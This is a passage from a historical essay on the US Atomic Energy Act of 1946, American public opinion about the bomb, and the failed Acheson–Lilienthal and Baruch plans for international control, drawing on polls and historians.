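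The scientists failed to persuade the senators of their basic argument, that there was no secret of the bomb to guard. TIME's *All Over Again* reported in 1946 that the members of McMahon's committee all wanted to keep the secret and disagreed only on whether civilians or the military should guard it. They had accepted the scientists' recommendation without accepting the reasoning behind it, so they had little reason to resist strict secrecy when the spy news came.

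### Laboratories, weapons and the decision to use them

"Civilian control" can mean three things, and the Act treated them differently.

Civilians got control of the laboratories. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned all fissionable material (the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs) and nearly all the plants that produced it. The law required the commission to support independent research, and a committee of nine civilians advised it on science. Officers could influence the commission through the Military Liaison Committee, which could appeal to the Secretary of War or of the Navy if it objected to the commission's actions on military matters. Either secretary could then take the matter to the President for a final decision.

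Civilian control of the weapons was less secure. The AEC could make bombs only with the President's consent, renewed at least once a year, and it kept the bombs it made. But the President could order it to hand weapons to the armed forces, or could let the armed forces make their own. In June 1946 the scientists' groups had campaigned against rumoured House amendments that would cripple the bill. One of these gave the President power to authorise the manufacture of atomic weapons, and section 6 of the Act contains nearly the same words.

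Presidents therefore did not need a new law to move the weapons. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry in an online collection of documents, explains that Truman's administration feared premature military use and left almost the entire stockpile with the AEC. The armed forces wanted custody, and Hewlett and Duncan describe a struggle over it in 1947 and 1948, a break in civilian custody during the Korean War, and a new formula in 1952. Civilian custody of the stockpile lasted only a few years, and from Eisenhower's presidency onwards the military held nearly every weapon.

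The Act does not specify who can order the use of the weapons. *The President and the Bomb* points out that the passage often cited as the legal basis for the President's sole authority to order a nuclear attack is about who holds the weapons. Truman had already reserved the decision to use them for himself when he halted the atomic bombing of Japan, before the scientists had formed any association, so they can't claim credit for this most important kind of civilian control. When the military later took custody of the bombs, it still needed the President's authority to use them, given directly or delegated in advance.

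### The price

Section 10 of the Act created a category called "restricted data". It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the AEC decided was safe to publish. The category applied regardless of source, so even a discovery by a physicist who worked alone and never saw a government document could be secret from the moment it was made. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". The scientists had argued that anyone could rediscover the facts of nature, and Congress responded with a law that could make those rediscoveries secret too.

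A court could impose death or life imprisonment for passing on restricted data, but only if the offender meant to injure the United States and the jury recommended the sentence. Someone who passed on data to help a foreign country, without meaning to injure the United States, faced at most twenty years in prison. The Act also required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people before they worked for the AEC or saw restricted data through its contractors, a requirement that affected far more scientists than the death penalty did.

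The Act also harmed Britain. British scientists had worked on the bomb, and in 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill had signed the Quebec agreement on cooperation. The Act barred exchanges with other countries on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed, and the restricted data rule cut off information about weapons. The Senate had not seen the Quebec agreement, and McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that if it had, there would have been no McMahon Act. Hewlett and Duncan describe a limited arrangement in 1948 to exchange technical information, which broke down, and talks that failed in 1950. British resentment of the Act contributed to the decision to build a British bomb, and full cooperation did not resume until 1958. The scientists' movement wanted fewer nuclear powers and freer science, but it had helped to pass a law that worked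 against both aims, though it had not asked for these clauses.

The AEC soon became mainly a weapons agency. Hewlett and Duncan, who wrote its official history, describe an "inexorable shift" between 1947 and 1952 from hopes for peaceful uses of atomic energy to the demands of national security. Power Magazine, a trade publication, argues more cynically that the military was happy to have civilians run a weak institution that mostly served military needs.

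The Act's defenders can argue that relations with the Soviet Union drove the production of bombs, and that an agency run by the Army would have made them too. By the end of 1952, the civilian agency was also supporting hundreds of nuclear scientists in their own laboratories and had a dozen experimental or research reactors. The scientists' groups were disappointed by parts of the Act but considered it a success overall, because it established civilian control and left room for an international agreement.

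The defence is weaker on secrecy. The spy scare contributed to the harsh clauses, but so did the scientists' success in October, which kept the question open until February. If Congress had passed the Army's bill in the autumn, the heaviest penalty would have been thirty years in prison. Congress might still have added the harsh clauses after the spy scare, but members who wanted the death penalty would have had to reopen a settled law.

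## Public awareness and public fear

The scientists had won civilian control mainly by lobbying Congress, but for international control they also wanted public support. Mian (2015) writes in *Out of the Nuclear Shadow* that the early scientists believed only an aroused public could curb the nuclear danger. Einstein wrote in June 1946 that they had to carry the facts of atomic energy "to the village square", because diplomats ultimately depended on what ordinary people decided.

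Knowing about a danger, fearing it, and backing a particular remedy for it are different things, though they are easily confused. Nearly everyone in 1946 knew that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. Fear is harder to measure, since someone can think an attack is likely without worrying much about it. Frightened people can also favour different remedies, including more American bombs. Melillo (2023), in *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans*, argues that the scientists naively assumed people would act on their message once they had enough information.

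### How the scientists reached the public

Drueding considers *One World or None* (Masters and Way, 1946), a 79-page book of essays, the movement's greatest educational effort. Its contributors included Einstein, Bohr, Oppenheimer, Szilard and Bethe. The physicist Eugene Wigner explained how the bomb worked, and Philip Morrison described what a small one would do to New York City. The paperback cost one dollar, sold 100,000 copies and received almost entirely favourable reviews, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007). The book became a bestseller, and a short film followed under the same title, which The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* calls terrifying.

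The scientists also lectured to citizens' groups across the country and gave frequent broadcasts and interviews. In February 1946 William Higinbotham, the Federation's chairman, asked the War Advertising Council, which produced public service advertising, to run a national campaign. As Melillo recounts, radio hosts and announcers began reading the campaign's messages in late summer, on popular programmes such as Bob Hope's and *Amos 'n' Andy*. One message in November compared ignorance of atomic energy to "a keg of dynamite" and told listeners they were sitting on it. Another advised them to read the newspapers and form discussion groups.

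Melillo mainly criticizes the campaign for frightening people without telling them what they could do to bring about international control. The scientists couldn't raise enough money for a pamphlet that would have explained more. They also disagreed about the remedy, as some wanted a stronger United Nations and others wanted a world government to which countries would surrender their armed forces.

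Journalists were also spreading much the same message. Freda Kirchwey, editor of *The Nation*, published an editorial called "One World or None" within days of Hiroshima, and the newscaster Raymond Gram Swing devoted his Friday broadcasts to atomic energy. A listener who worried about the bomb in 1946 may never have heard a scientist speak about it.

### What people knew

For the most careful study of opinion, researchers surveyed the public in June 1946, before the US Navy's atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and again in August, using ordinary polling and more intensive interviews. A committee of the Social Science Research Council planned the study, and two foundations paid for it through Cornell University. *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs* (Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues, 1947) contains the full results, and the book *American opinion on world affairs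 in the atomic age* (Cottrell and Eberhart, 1948) is based on them. Eberhart (1947) had already summarised the interviews for readers of the *Bulletin*.

She reported that 98 per cent of Americans had heard of the atomic bomb, including people who had never heard of the United Nations. The scientists can claim little credit for this, because the world learned about the bomb from the bombing of Hiroshima, before they had formed any association. Pollsters could not have asked about the bomb earlier because the project was secret, so the polls provide no baseline for measuring how much the scientists added to public awareness.

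A better test is whether people accepted the scientists' two main factual claims, that other countries could build the bomb and that there was no defence against it. Most people accepted the first claim from the start. *The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1946) lists a Gallup poll released on 27 October 1945, when the scientists had only just begun to speak in public. In that poll, 65 per cent expected other nations to develop atomic bombs and 22 per cent thought the United States could keep the secret. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), a dissertation on opinion polls and arms control, compares two versions of a question from September 1945. Only 5 per cent more people agreed when the question mentioned that scientists expected the bomb to spread.

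The public was much less willing to believe that there was no defence. A quarter of Eberhart's respondents said there was none, but well over a third thought the United States would develop one before other countries had the bomb. They reasoned that if scientists could invent the bomb, they could invent a defence against it, which meant that the success at Los Alamos gave people a reason to doubt the scientists' warning.

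Fewer than one person in a hundred had learned most of what they knew about the bomb from books, so *One World or None* could have reached most people only indirectly. Fewer than four in ten said they listened to radio programmes on world affairs, which makes the choice of comedy and quiz shows for the advertising campaign look sensible. But the campaign was only starting at the time of the August interviews, so we cannot tell from Eberhart's figures whether it worked.

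### What people feared

Most Americans thought the danger was real. In December 1945 the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), an academic polling organisation, asked about the danger that atomic bombs would kill most people in the world's cities in another world war. Jackson reports that 83 per cent called it a very real danger. In response to a companion question, 59 per cent saw a very real danger that someone would use the bomb against the United States within 25 years.

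Yet when Gallup asked in October what the country's most important problem would be in the next year, only 2 per cent said controlling the atomic bomb. Jobs came first, with 42 per cent. The following summer, half of Eberhart's respondents said they were not at all worried about the bomb, and only a quarter admitted to being worried.

Most of the unworried people said they were busy, that worrying would not help, or that the problem belonged to the government. Only about one in seven gave a reason to the effect that the bomb posed no threat. One person knew that the bomb could destroy whole cities but said, "I let the government worry about it." An apple picker who earned a dollar a bushel saw no need to worry and said, "Let it come."

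Some people even found the bomb's power reassuring, arguing that no government would dare to start a war if any war would destroy both sides. Eberhart thought descriptions of the bomb's inescapable power might give people a kind of psychological refuge. She also doubted that repeating the scientists' two claims would make the public much more concerned, since people could accept both without changing how they thought about the bomb. People may admit to less worry than they feel, but her interviews fit the Gallup result well.

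### Which remedies people backed

Support for international control depended heavily on how pollsters described it, as three results in Jackson's compilation show.

| Poll and release date | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, October 1945 | Put the secret of the bomb under the UN Security Council, or keep it in the United States | 17% UN, 71% United States |
| NORC, November 1945 | Rely on the world organisation to prevent any country from using atomic bombs, or on making better bombs than anyone else | 48% world organisation, 43% better bombs |
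| NORC, December 1945 | If the world organisation tries to prevent atomic war, a world ban with international detectives, or an atomic-armed world police force while countries remain free to build bombs | 54% ban, 31% armed police |

The December figure is weaker than it looks, because NORC asked only which plan would have the best chance of working. Still, although the public wanted to keep the secret, it clearly did not oppose every form of international control.

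Eberhart's interviews help explain the difference. Her respondents overwhelmingly opposed giving the United Nations control of the bomb, but most understood this as handing the secret to foreign countries. Many had said a moment earlier that those countries would soon build bombs anyway, but did not connect the two answers. A third of the public could not say what the United Nations was for.

Graham examined 131 questions from 39 surveys and found a similar pattern over the following years. At first, between 70 and 79 per cent supported negotiating for international control. Support later fell, but a majority or plurality still favoured talks in 1950. The public also strongly favoured international inspection, and between 1947 and 1949 a narrow majority supported putting American atomic factories under an international agency. But people firmly rejected sharing the secret in every survey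 from August 1945 to October 1946, despite the scientists' argument that there was no secret to share.

### Did the fear backfire?

The historian Paul Boyer argues in *By the Bomb's Early Light* that the scientists' campaign ended up helping policies they opposed. The scientists raised public fear of the bomb, hoping that frightened people would demand international control of it. The fear did not produce that demand, but officials later used it to win support for rearmament and civil defence, the preparation of civilians to survive an attack.

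Boyer is right that the scientists meant to frighten people. Oppenheimer wrote in January 1946 that it would not help to "rub the edges off this new terror". He thought the terror created an opportunity to prevent war. The advertising campaign used fear for the same reason. It is less clear that the scientists frightened many people who were not already afraid. Most Americans saw the bomb as a serious danger by December 1945, before *One World or None* or the radio messages, and most were not worried about it the next summer.

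Fear did not produce majority support for sharing the secret of the atomic bomb, but majorities did support negotiations and inspection. In March 1946 a majority even accepted international control if it meant that the United States would stop making atomic bombs and destroy the ones it had. The claim that fear failed to produce support for world control is therefore too broad. However, the campaign did not make the public care enough about these measures to punish politicians who ignored them.

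Public opinion then moved towards building bombs. Graham estimates that 48 per cent opposed continued production in the autumn of 1945, but only about a quarter did by November 1946. No pollster repeated a question word for word, so he trusts the direction of the change but not its size. In June 1946, 52 per cent opposed giving American bombs to an international body without waiting for other countries to act, and by the end of the year 68 per cent opposed a unilateral step of this kind.

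Distrust of the Soviet Union explains this change at least as well as fear of the bomb does. The share of Americans who expected the Soviet Union to cooperate with the United States averaged 48 per cent from July 1942 to September 1945, 37 per cent over the next fifteen months, and 22 per cent from February 1947 to 1949. Eberhart's respondents often linked their wish to keep the secret to their doubts about Russia. *One World or None* did little to address such doubts, because it did not treat Russia as a potential enemy. In October 1945, an editorial in *The Nation* had already judged "the immediate fears of a possible foe" politically stronger than the more distant fear of atomic destruction.

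Graham found that news of the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, strengthened support for control for a while. If fear of the bomb readily became support for rearmament, as Boyer argued, the news should have weakened it. Support for negotiations rose above 60 per cent, as did support for halting production as part of an international agreement. Eight months later, support for negotiations had fallen back below 60 per cent.

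Graham adds that officials had expected the news to cause public hysteria. He considers this mistaken belief a major reason they decided to drastically enlarge the stockpile and build the hydrogen bomb. If he is right, officials' expectation of public fear contributed more to rearmament than public fear itself did.

Civil defence came to prominence later still. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes the school drills, sirens and evacuation plans of the 1950s. In 1961, after President John F. Kennedy called on television for fallout shelters, his administration distributed 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet. By then the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles, and the government was spreading fear without help from the scientists of 1946. Boyer's evidence also shows that fear could work against official policy. In 1959 the head of civil defence complained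 that *On the Beach*, a film about the last survivors of a nuclear war, left people feeling hopeless and undermined efforts to make them prepare. Late that year 77 per cent of Americans wanted a temporary halt to nuclear testing to continue.

### Later revulsion against nuclear weapons

A defender of the scientists can reply that their work had its main effect over decades, by making Americans see nuclear weapons as abhorrent. Americans' approval of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did fall. It was 85 per cent in August 1945, and Stanford CISAC's *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* reports 57 per cent in 2005 and 46 per cent in 2015, though the wording of the questions varied.

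In 2015, researchers repeated a *Fortune* poll published in November 1945, which allows a more exact comparison. In 1945, 22.7 per cent said the United States should quickly have used many more atomic bombs before Japan had a chance to surrender, and 4.5 per cent said it should have used none. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), fewer than 3 per cent wanted more bombs in 2015 and 14.4 per cent wanted none. The share who would have preferred a demonstration on an unpopulated area first, close to what the Franck Report had proposed, rose from 13.8 to 31.6 per cent.

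The early movement had some links to the later protests. Dexter Masters, who co-edited *One World or None*, later wrote *The Accident*, one of the novels Boyer uses to trace the nuclear fears of the 1950s. Szilard founded one of the groups that campaigned against testing. Big Think's *The Historic Roots, and Impacts, of Our Nuclear Fear* summarises the historian Spencer Weart's argument that nuclear fear turned a tiny pacifist group into the first global protest movement.

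But the later campaigners had reasons for alarm that did not come from the scientists of 1946. The journalist John Hersey described the survivors' experiences in *Hiroshima*. In 1954 radioactive ash from American tests sickened Japanese fishermen 85 miles away, and by 1959 radioactive strontium was appearing in American wheat and milk. Some of the public was also uneasy before most of the scientists' campaign took place. In a Gallup poll released on 1 December 1945, 34 per cent wished that nobody had discovered the atomic bomb.

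Public worry also rose and fell with events. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but only 16 per cent did in 1965, after the superpowers had agreed a partial test ban. This decline makes it hard to trace the attitudes of 2015 back to a book and some radio messages from 1946. It does not refute the defenders' case, because people can stop worrying about a weapon and still think its use wrong.

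## The failed attempt at international control

The scientists wanted international control more than anything else, and for a few months in 1946 the US government appeared to want it too. A State Department panel that included Oppenheimer designed a scheme, Truman's representative took an amended version to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union refused it. Historians still disagree about whether the Soviet Union would have accepted the original scheme. If it would have, Washington threw away a chance to avoid the arms race by amending it; if not, no amount of lobbying at home could have secured international control.

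### Writing the Acheson–Lilienthal Report

International control had official backing before the panel met. In November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared, as the scientists had been saying, that no country could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons and that there was no adequate military defence against them. That month Bush gave Byrnes, by then Secretary of State, a plan to share scientific information, set up United Nations inspections and finally convert American bombs to peaceful uses. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that Byrnes adopted a version of the plan after realising that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviet Union. At a conference in Moscow in December, Stalin agreed that the United Nations should have an atomic energy commission.

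On 7 January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee to prepare the American position, partly to keep atomic diplomacy in his own department and away from Congress. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired it, and the other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former War Department official. They decided they needed a full study of the facts, and on 23 January they appointed five consultants to write one. Groves had tried to get his own technical advisers appointed instead.

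The consultants' chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. Chester Barnard was president of a telephone company, Harry Winne was an engineering executive at General Electric, and Charles Thomas was technical director of the chemical company Monsanto. Oppenheimer was the only physicist. He taught the others how atomic energy worked and then did most of the drafting, which let him include many of the movement's ideas. According to an article by Los Alamos National Laboratory, Wellerstein attributes the report's philosophy largely to Oppenheimer's beliefs about what international control had to be based on.

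The consultants worked almost full-time for more than seven weeks and visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. At first they expected to list several options without recommending any, but by 16 March they had agreed on a plan. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) called the plan a place to begin. The State Department published the report on 28 March as a basis for public discussion, not as government policy.

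### Why inspection was not enough

Most people who had thought about the problem, including the consultants at first, wanted governments to renounce atomic bombs and let international inspectors check that they complied. The consultants later agreed unanimously that this would not be a sufficient safeguard. Producing atomic power involves much of the same work as producing bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with its material. A single uranium-enrichment plant that used diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments.

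The consultants doubted that capable scientists would want a job as dreary as inspection. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the people they were watching, and could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Fear would make inspection harder, because a government that suspected its rival of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

These are good objections, but inspection has since worked better than the consultants expected. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, agreed in the 1960s, leaves reactors and enrichment plants under national control and relies on inspectors to check them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty has been relatively successful. They think it became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable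 to the other's weapons and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The treaty also let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, so its inspectors have had an easier task than the one the consultants were considering.

### Separating safe work from dangerous work

The consultants wanted an international body to take over only the work that could lead to bombs. They called an activity dangerous if it helped to obtain the raw materials, produce enough plutonium or uranium-235 (the rare form of uranium used in bombs), or turn these into weapons. They classed mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives as dangerous, and small research reactors and the use of radioactive tracers in medicine as safe.

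They could draw this line more easily because no one could make an atomic explosive without uranium. Thorium, a more abundant metal, could also yield one, but only with a substantial amount of uranium to start the process. The hydrogen bomb, which the United States first tested in 1952, still depended on uranium because it takes an ordinary atomic explosion to set one off.

Large power reactors were the difficult case because governments and companies would want to own them, but each reactor would hold a lot of dangerous material. Oppenheimer suggested "denaturing" the fuel by mixing in another isotope, a form of the same element with a different atomic weight. The mixture would still run a reactor but would not readily explode, and ordinary chemical methods could not separate the isotopes. The consultants estimated that a country diverting the fuel from one such reactor might need two or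 three years to make a few weapons.

The report's weakest technical claim was that nuclear material could be denatured to make it unusable in bombs. The consultants admitted that a country with enough engineering skill could remove the denaturant, and that new discoveries might make denatured material usable in bombs. The method raised so many public questions that Groves called together leading Manhattan Project scientists to assess it, according to a State Department press release of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Groves and other scientists criticised the report for relying on the idea. Zaidi and Dafoe call denaturing highly speculative, say that history has not borne it out, and think the planners could plausibly have foreseen this.

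The plan could still have been possible without denaturing, but much less attractive. The consultants estimated that internationally owned plants would produce about half of all atomic power, and nations or companies could compete to produce the other half in safe reactors. Without a safe fuel for large reactors, the international body would have had to own or closely guard the reactors producing that other half too. The case for international ownership of mines and enrichment plants did not depend on denaturing.

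### International ownership

The new body, the Atomic Development Authority, would control the world's uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and license others to do safe work. Its staff would do research as well as inspections, which the consultants thought would attract better people and keep them up to date.

Ownership would also make violations easier to recognise. If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found a mine would have to work out where the ore was going. With the Authority as the only legal owner, anyone else's uranium mine or plutonium reactor would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

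This reasoning works well for a known mine or reactor but is less helpful for an undiscovered one, and the consultants were inconsistent about how likely a site was to stay undiscovered. Barnard and colleagues wrote early in the report that a country might be able to conceal even a vast bomb programme, but later wrote that such an effort "should be impossible to hide". Their plan also needed a lot of access. The Authority's geologists would have had a right to survey any region again as knowledge improved, and an international court might have asked a government to open a suspected plant to the Authority.

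Zaidi and Dafoe think international control faced a basic obstacle, because any monitoring that gave the United States enough information about Soviet work would have exposed the Soviet Union to what its leaders considered a grave danger. The consultants had foreseen how much resentment inspectors would cause, but a foreign-run mine and a team of foreign geologists would have raised much the same fear.

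The consultants also considered what would happen if a government seized the Authority's plants. They did not think United Nations guards could prevent this, so they wanted the Authority to distribute its plants and stockpiles among countries. Other countries would then have similar ones on their own territory, and would have time to respond before the seized plant produced a threat. The estimate of two or three years' warning applied to denatured reactor fuel. The seizure of a plant that made material fit for bombs would presumably have given much less.

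A warning is useful only if other countries act on it, and the consultants did not say how those countries should respond. Distributing the plants evenly also meant that, if the system collapsed, several countries could have begun an arms race from similar positions. The consultants accepted this risk because they expected the American lead to shrink greatly within five to twenty years anyway.

The consultants left the timetable almost entirely open. The Authority's first major task would be to survey and control raw materials, while the United States could go on making bombs until some later, unspecified stage. They argued that the order of the steps could decide whether governments accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked, so they left it to diplomats. They did not say whether existing bombs would be destroyed or passed to the United Nations. Leaving these points open made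 the report easier for Americans with different views to support, but it also left unanswered the question the Soviet government would care about most.

### Baruch's changes

In March 1946 Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a wealthy financier, to represent the United States on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch was acceptable to Congress and to conservatives, and Truman gave him the power to shape policy as well as present it. He chose advisers who were friends and associates with little knowledge of atomic matters, and he refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the report. On 14 June he told the commission that it had come to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

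The table compares the original report with Baruch's plan and with the proposal that the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made five days later. The entries for the report are based on Barnard and colleagues, and those for the other two are based on Zaidi and Dafoe.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The Authority runs all dangerous work, including mining | The Authority owns or manages work that could threaten world security, but private industry mines and refines | Stay in national hands |
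| Punishment | Not specified | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly including atomic attack | Each country punishes violations under its own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not discussed in detail | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |
| First step | Control of raw materials | A survey of Soviet resources | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up at a later stage, with no date set | Kept during the early stages | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

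Baruch's demand for punishment addressed a gap in the report. But in 1946 only the United States could have carried out an atomic attack on a violator, so the Soviet government had good reason to see the demand as an American threat.

The veto caused the most argument, though it probably mattered least. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council could block the council's decisions, and Baruch wanted to remove that power in atomic matters so that no country could block its own punishment. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, all thought this would make little difference. They reasoned that if a major power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would already have collapsed, and the other countries would be free to respond, even by going to war, whatever the council decided. But Baruch had told the American public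 that the issue was vital, which left him little room to give way.

Wallace made a better objection to the order of the stages in September 1946. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both while the United States kept its bombs, factories and bases and decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, since the United States could have left the process after the survey and lost almost nothing.

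But the original report was open to much the same objection, since it also began with raw materials and let the United States keep its bombs in the meantime. Baruch made the sequence more rigid and left less room to negotiate than the consultants had, but he changed the opening bargain less than his critics suggest.

His change to mining may have damaged the design more. If private companies could mine uranium, finding a mine would no longer prove a violation, and inspectors would again have to find out where the ore was going, which international ownership was supposed to make unnecessary.

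Historians disagree about what Baruch intended. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest he wanted credit for a plan of his own, less risk for the United States if the scheme failed, and freedom for private business. They also cite Shane Maddock's view that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. By contrast, the foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls the plan an early and serious attempt at control. Baruch may well have believed in his plan yet been content to see it fail. He thought it offered as much as the United States safely could, and that without an agreement the country would stay ahead in atomic weapons for decades.

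### The Soviet proposal and the December vote

Gromyko presented the Soviet proposal on 19 June. It would have banned the production and use of atomic weapons. One committee would have organised the exchange of scientific information, and another would have seen that countries obeyed the treaty. Both would have worked under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs almost at once, with no reliable way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

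American officials could not have accepted this, and historians doubt that the Soviet government expected them to. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* that the Soviet government wanted to win a propaganda contest and perhaps to learn more about the American programme. Baruch's team did not want to reject the proposal openly so soon, but told reporters anonymously that the United States could not accept it.

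Neither government stopped its bomb programme during the talks. By the middle of 1946 Truman's administration had given up any hope of agreement and continued the talks for propaganda. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, arrived in New York sounding conciliatory, then attacked the Baruch Plan before the General Assembly and called Baruch "conceited". In December ten members of the Atomic Energy Commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The majority meant little, because a system of control without the Soviet Union could not prevent a Soviet bomb.

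Some of the scheme's original supporters soon lost hope. In 1947 Oppenheimer met Frederick Osborn, Baruch's successor, to ask that the United States withdraw from the talks.

### What Stalin wanted

Stalin had started a bomb programme in 1943, after his spies told him about the American and British work. *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024) says that Stalin gave it top priority after Hiroshima, reportedly telling the programme's leaders that the bomb had destroyed the balance of power. By the time Baruch spoke, the Soviet programme had been a national priority for ten months.

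Zaidi and Dafoe argue that Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control. They draw on the work of Craig and Radchenko, Vladislav Zubok, and the historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* and is one of the main authorities on Soviet policy. Stalin does not seem to have feared the bomb's destructive effects or an arms race, and he thought he could catch up or compensate with conventional forces. He valued scientific exchange as a way to extract American knowledge. He also opposed letting foreign missions work in the Soviet Union, which would have ruled out the surveys and plants in both the original report and Baruch's version.

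Holloway quotes Gromyko, who said forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Gromyko had presented the Soviet case himself, but he was speaking with hindsight. His reason was that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Stalin's refusal may therefore have been partly a response to what he expected the United States to do, and we cannot tell from Gromyko's remark how Stalin would have answered an offer he believed.

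Historians also know much less about the Soviet side than about the American one. The conclusion about Stalin rests mainly on his consistent behaviour, such as supporting the bomb programme and resisting foreign inspectors, which is better evidence than a late recollection.

### Would the original report have succeeded?

Critics of American policy have a strong case that the United States did not make a serious effort to reach agreement. Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, the history that Zaidi and Dafoe consider most detailed and reliable, supplies much of the evidence. Officials valued the bomb for its diplomatic power and as a defence for Europe while American armies were shrinking. Barton Bernstein shows how Truman bypassed his existing atomic experts and the State Department by choosing Baruch. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues blame the plan's terms and conclude that the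 Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

Holloway, Craig and Radchenko reach a different conclusion because they study the Soviet side. Their evidence suggests that Stalin wanted a bomb and would have refused even a fairer offer. The two conclusions don't really conflict, because the United States may have been happy to see its offer fail even if Stalin would have rejected a better one.

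The report would very probably have failed even without amendments. It required foreign surveys on Soviet territory, began with Soviet raw materials, and let the Americans keep their bombs for years. It might also have failed in Washington, because the public opposed sharing the secret of the bomb. A timetable more generous to the Soviets could have made the plan more acceptable in Moscow, but it would have been harder to get through the Senate.

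Baruch's changes still let the Soviet government object to losing its veto and to the threat of punishment without having to say whether it would accept international ownership. If he had presented the original report and the Soviets had refused it, other governments and later historians would have learned more about what Stalin wanted.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes prevented agreement, any of which might have been enough on its own, and that clearer policymaking would probably not have changed the result. They think only very different circumstances might have led to agreement, such as equal military power, fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, or leaders who worried much more about a long arms race. They also mention Zubok's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

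In 1944, before Hiroshima made the Soviet programme urgent, Bohr wanted the Allies to talk to Stalin about the bomb. Von Hippel writes that Roosevelt was interested and Churchill blocked the idea, but Zaidi and Dafoe say that Bohr left Roosevelt with little more than a suspicion that Bohr was a security risk. An earlier conversation might have reduced Soviet distrust, but it would not have removed Stalin's reasons for wanting a bomb, and his programme had already begun by 1944.

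### Secrecy and trust

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that secrecy gave power to the people who controlled information, made American decisions worse and often hindered cooperation. Groves is their main example. He usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and few people could challenge him because they assumed he had seen secret evidence. Bush, Conant and Szilard expected a Soviet bomb much sooner, but secrecy rules kept them from making their case in 1944 and early 1945. Officials had little reason to give up American weapons in return for Soviet restraint if they believed Groves.

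American diplomats were bargaining without knowing how many atomic bombs their country had. In a plan of January 1946, the military assumed that the Air Force would have 196, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him the true number in 1947.

The link between secrecy and distrust of the Soviet Union is less certain, and Zaidi and Dafoe say only that secrecy may have contributed to that distrust. The spy news of February 1946 did more obvious harm, because it reduced public support for cooperation just as the consultants were writing their report. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that secrecy can sometimes help diplomacy, by letting leaders make conciliatory offers that their own public would punish. Stalin had spies in the project, so he did not need American officials to tell him about the bomb. More openness in Washington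 would have given Americans a better idea of how long their advantage would last, but international control would still have required Stalin to open his country to foreigners.

### The scientists' part in the failure

The design's main faults were that it relied on denaturing and lacked rules for what countries should do after a violation, but these faults did not cause the failure in 1946. The governments never got far enough to argue about denaturing, and diplomats could have added enforcement rules, since the plan's designers called it a starting point.

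The scientists had more influence at home, but it did not last. The campaigners outside government deserve only part of the credit for America's decision to propose international control, because Bush and Conant had urged it since 1944 and Byrnes took it up for his own reasons. Oppenheimer had more effect on the proposal's form. Without him, the other consultants could not have written such a detailed plan, and the plan might have relied on inspection, as Bush's had.

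The movement lost control of the proposal when Truman appointed Baruch. The scientists were unhappy with the choice, but it caught them unprepared and they found no effective response. Oppenheimer could not appeal to Truman, who had disliked him since a meeting in October 1945 and later called him a "cry-baby scientist".

The campaign for the McMahon bill also took up much of the scientists' time in the spring and summer of 1946. Bernstein, quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, found that they gave "far more energy and thought" to civilian control that year than to American plans for international control. That left them less time to examine the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and Baruch's changes to it. If they had kept Baruch from changing the report, the United States would have made a better offer, though Stalin probably would still have rejected it.

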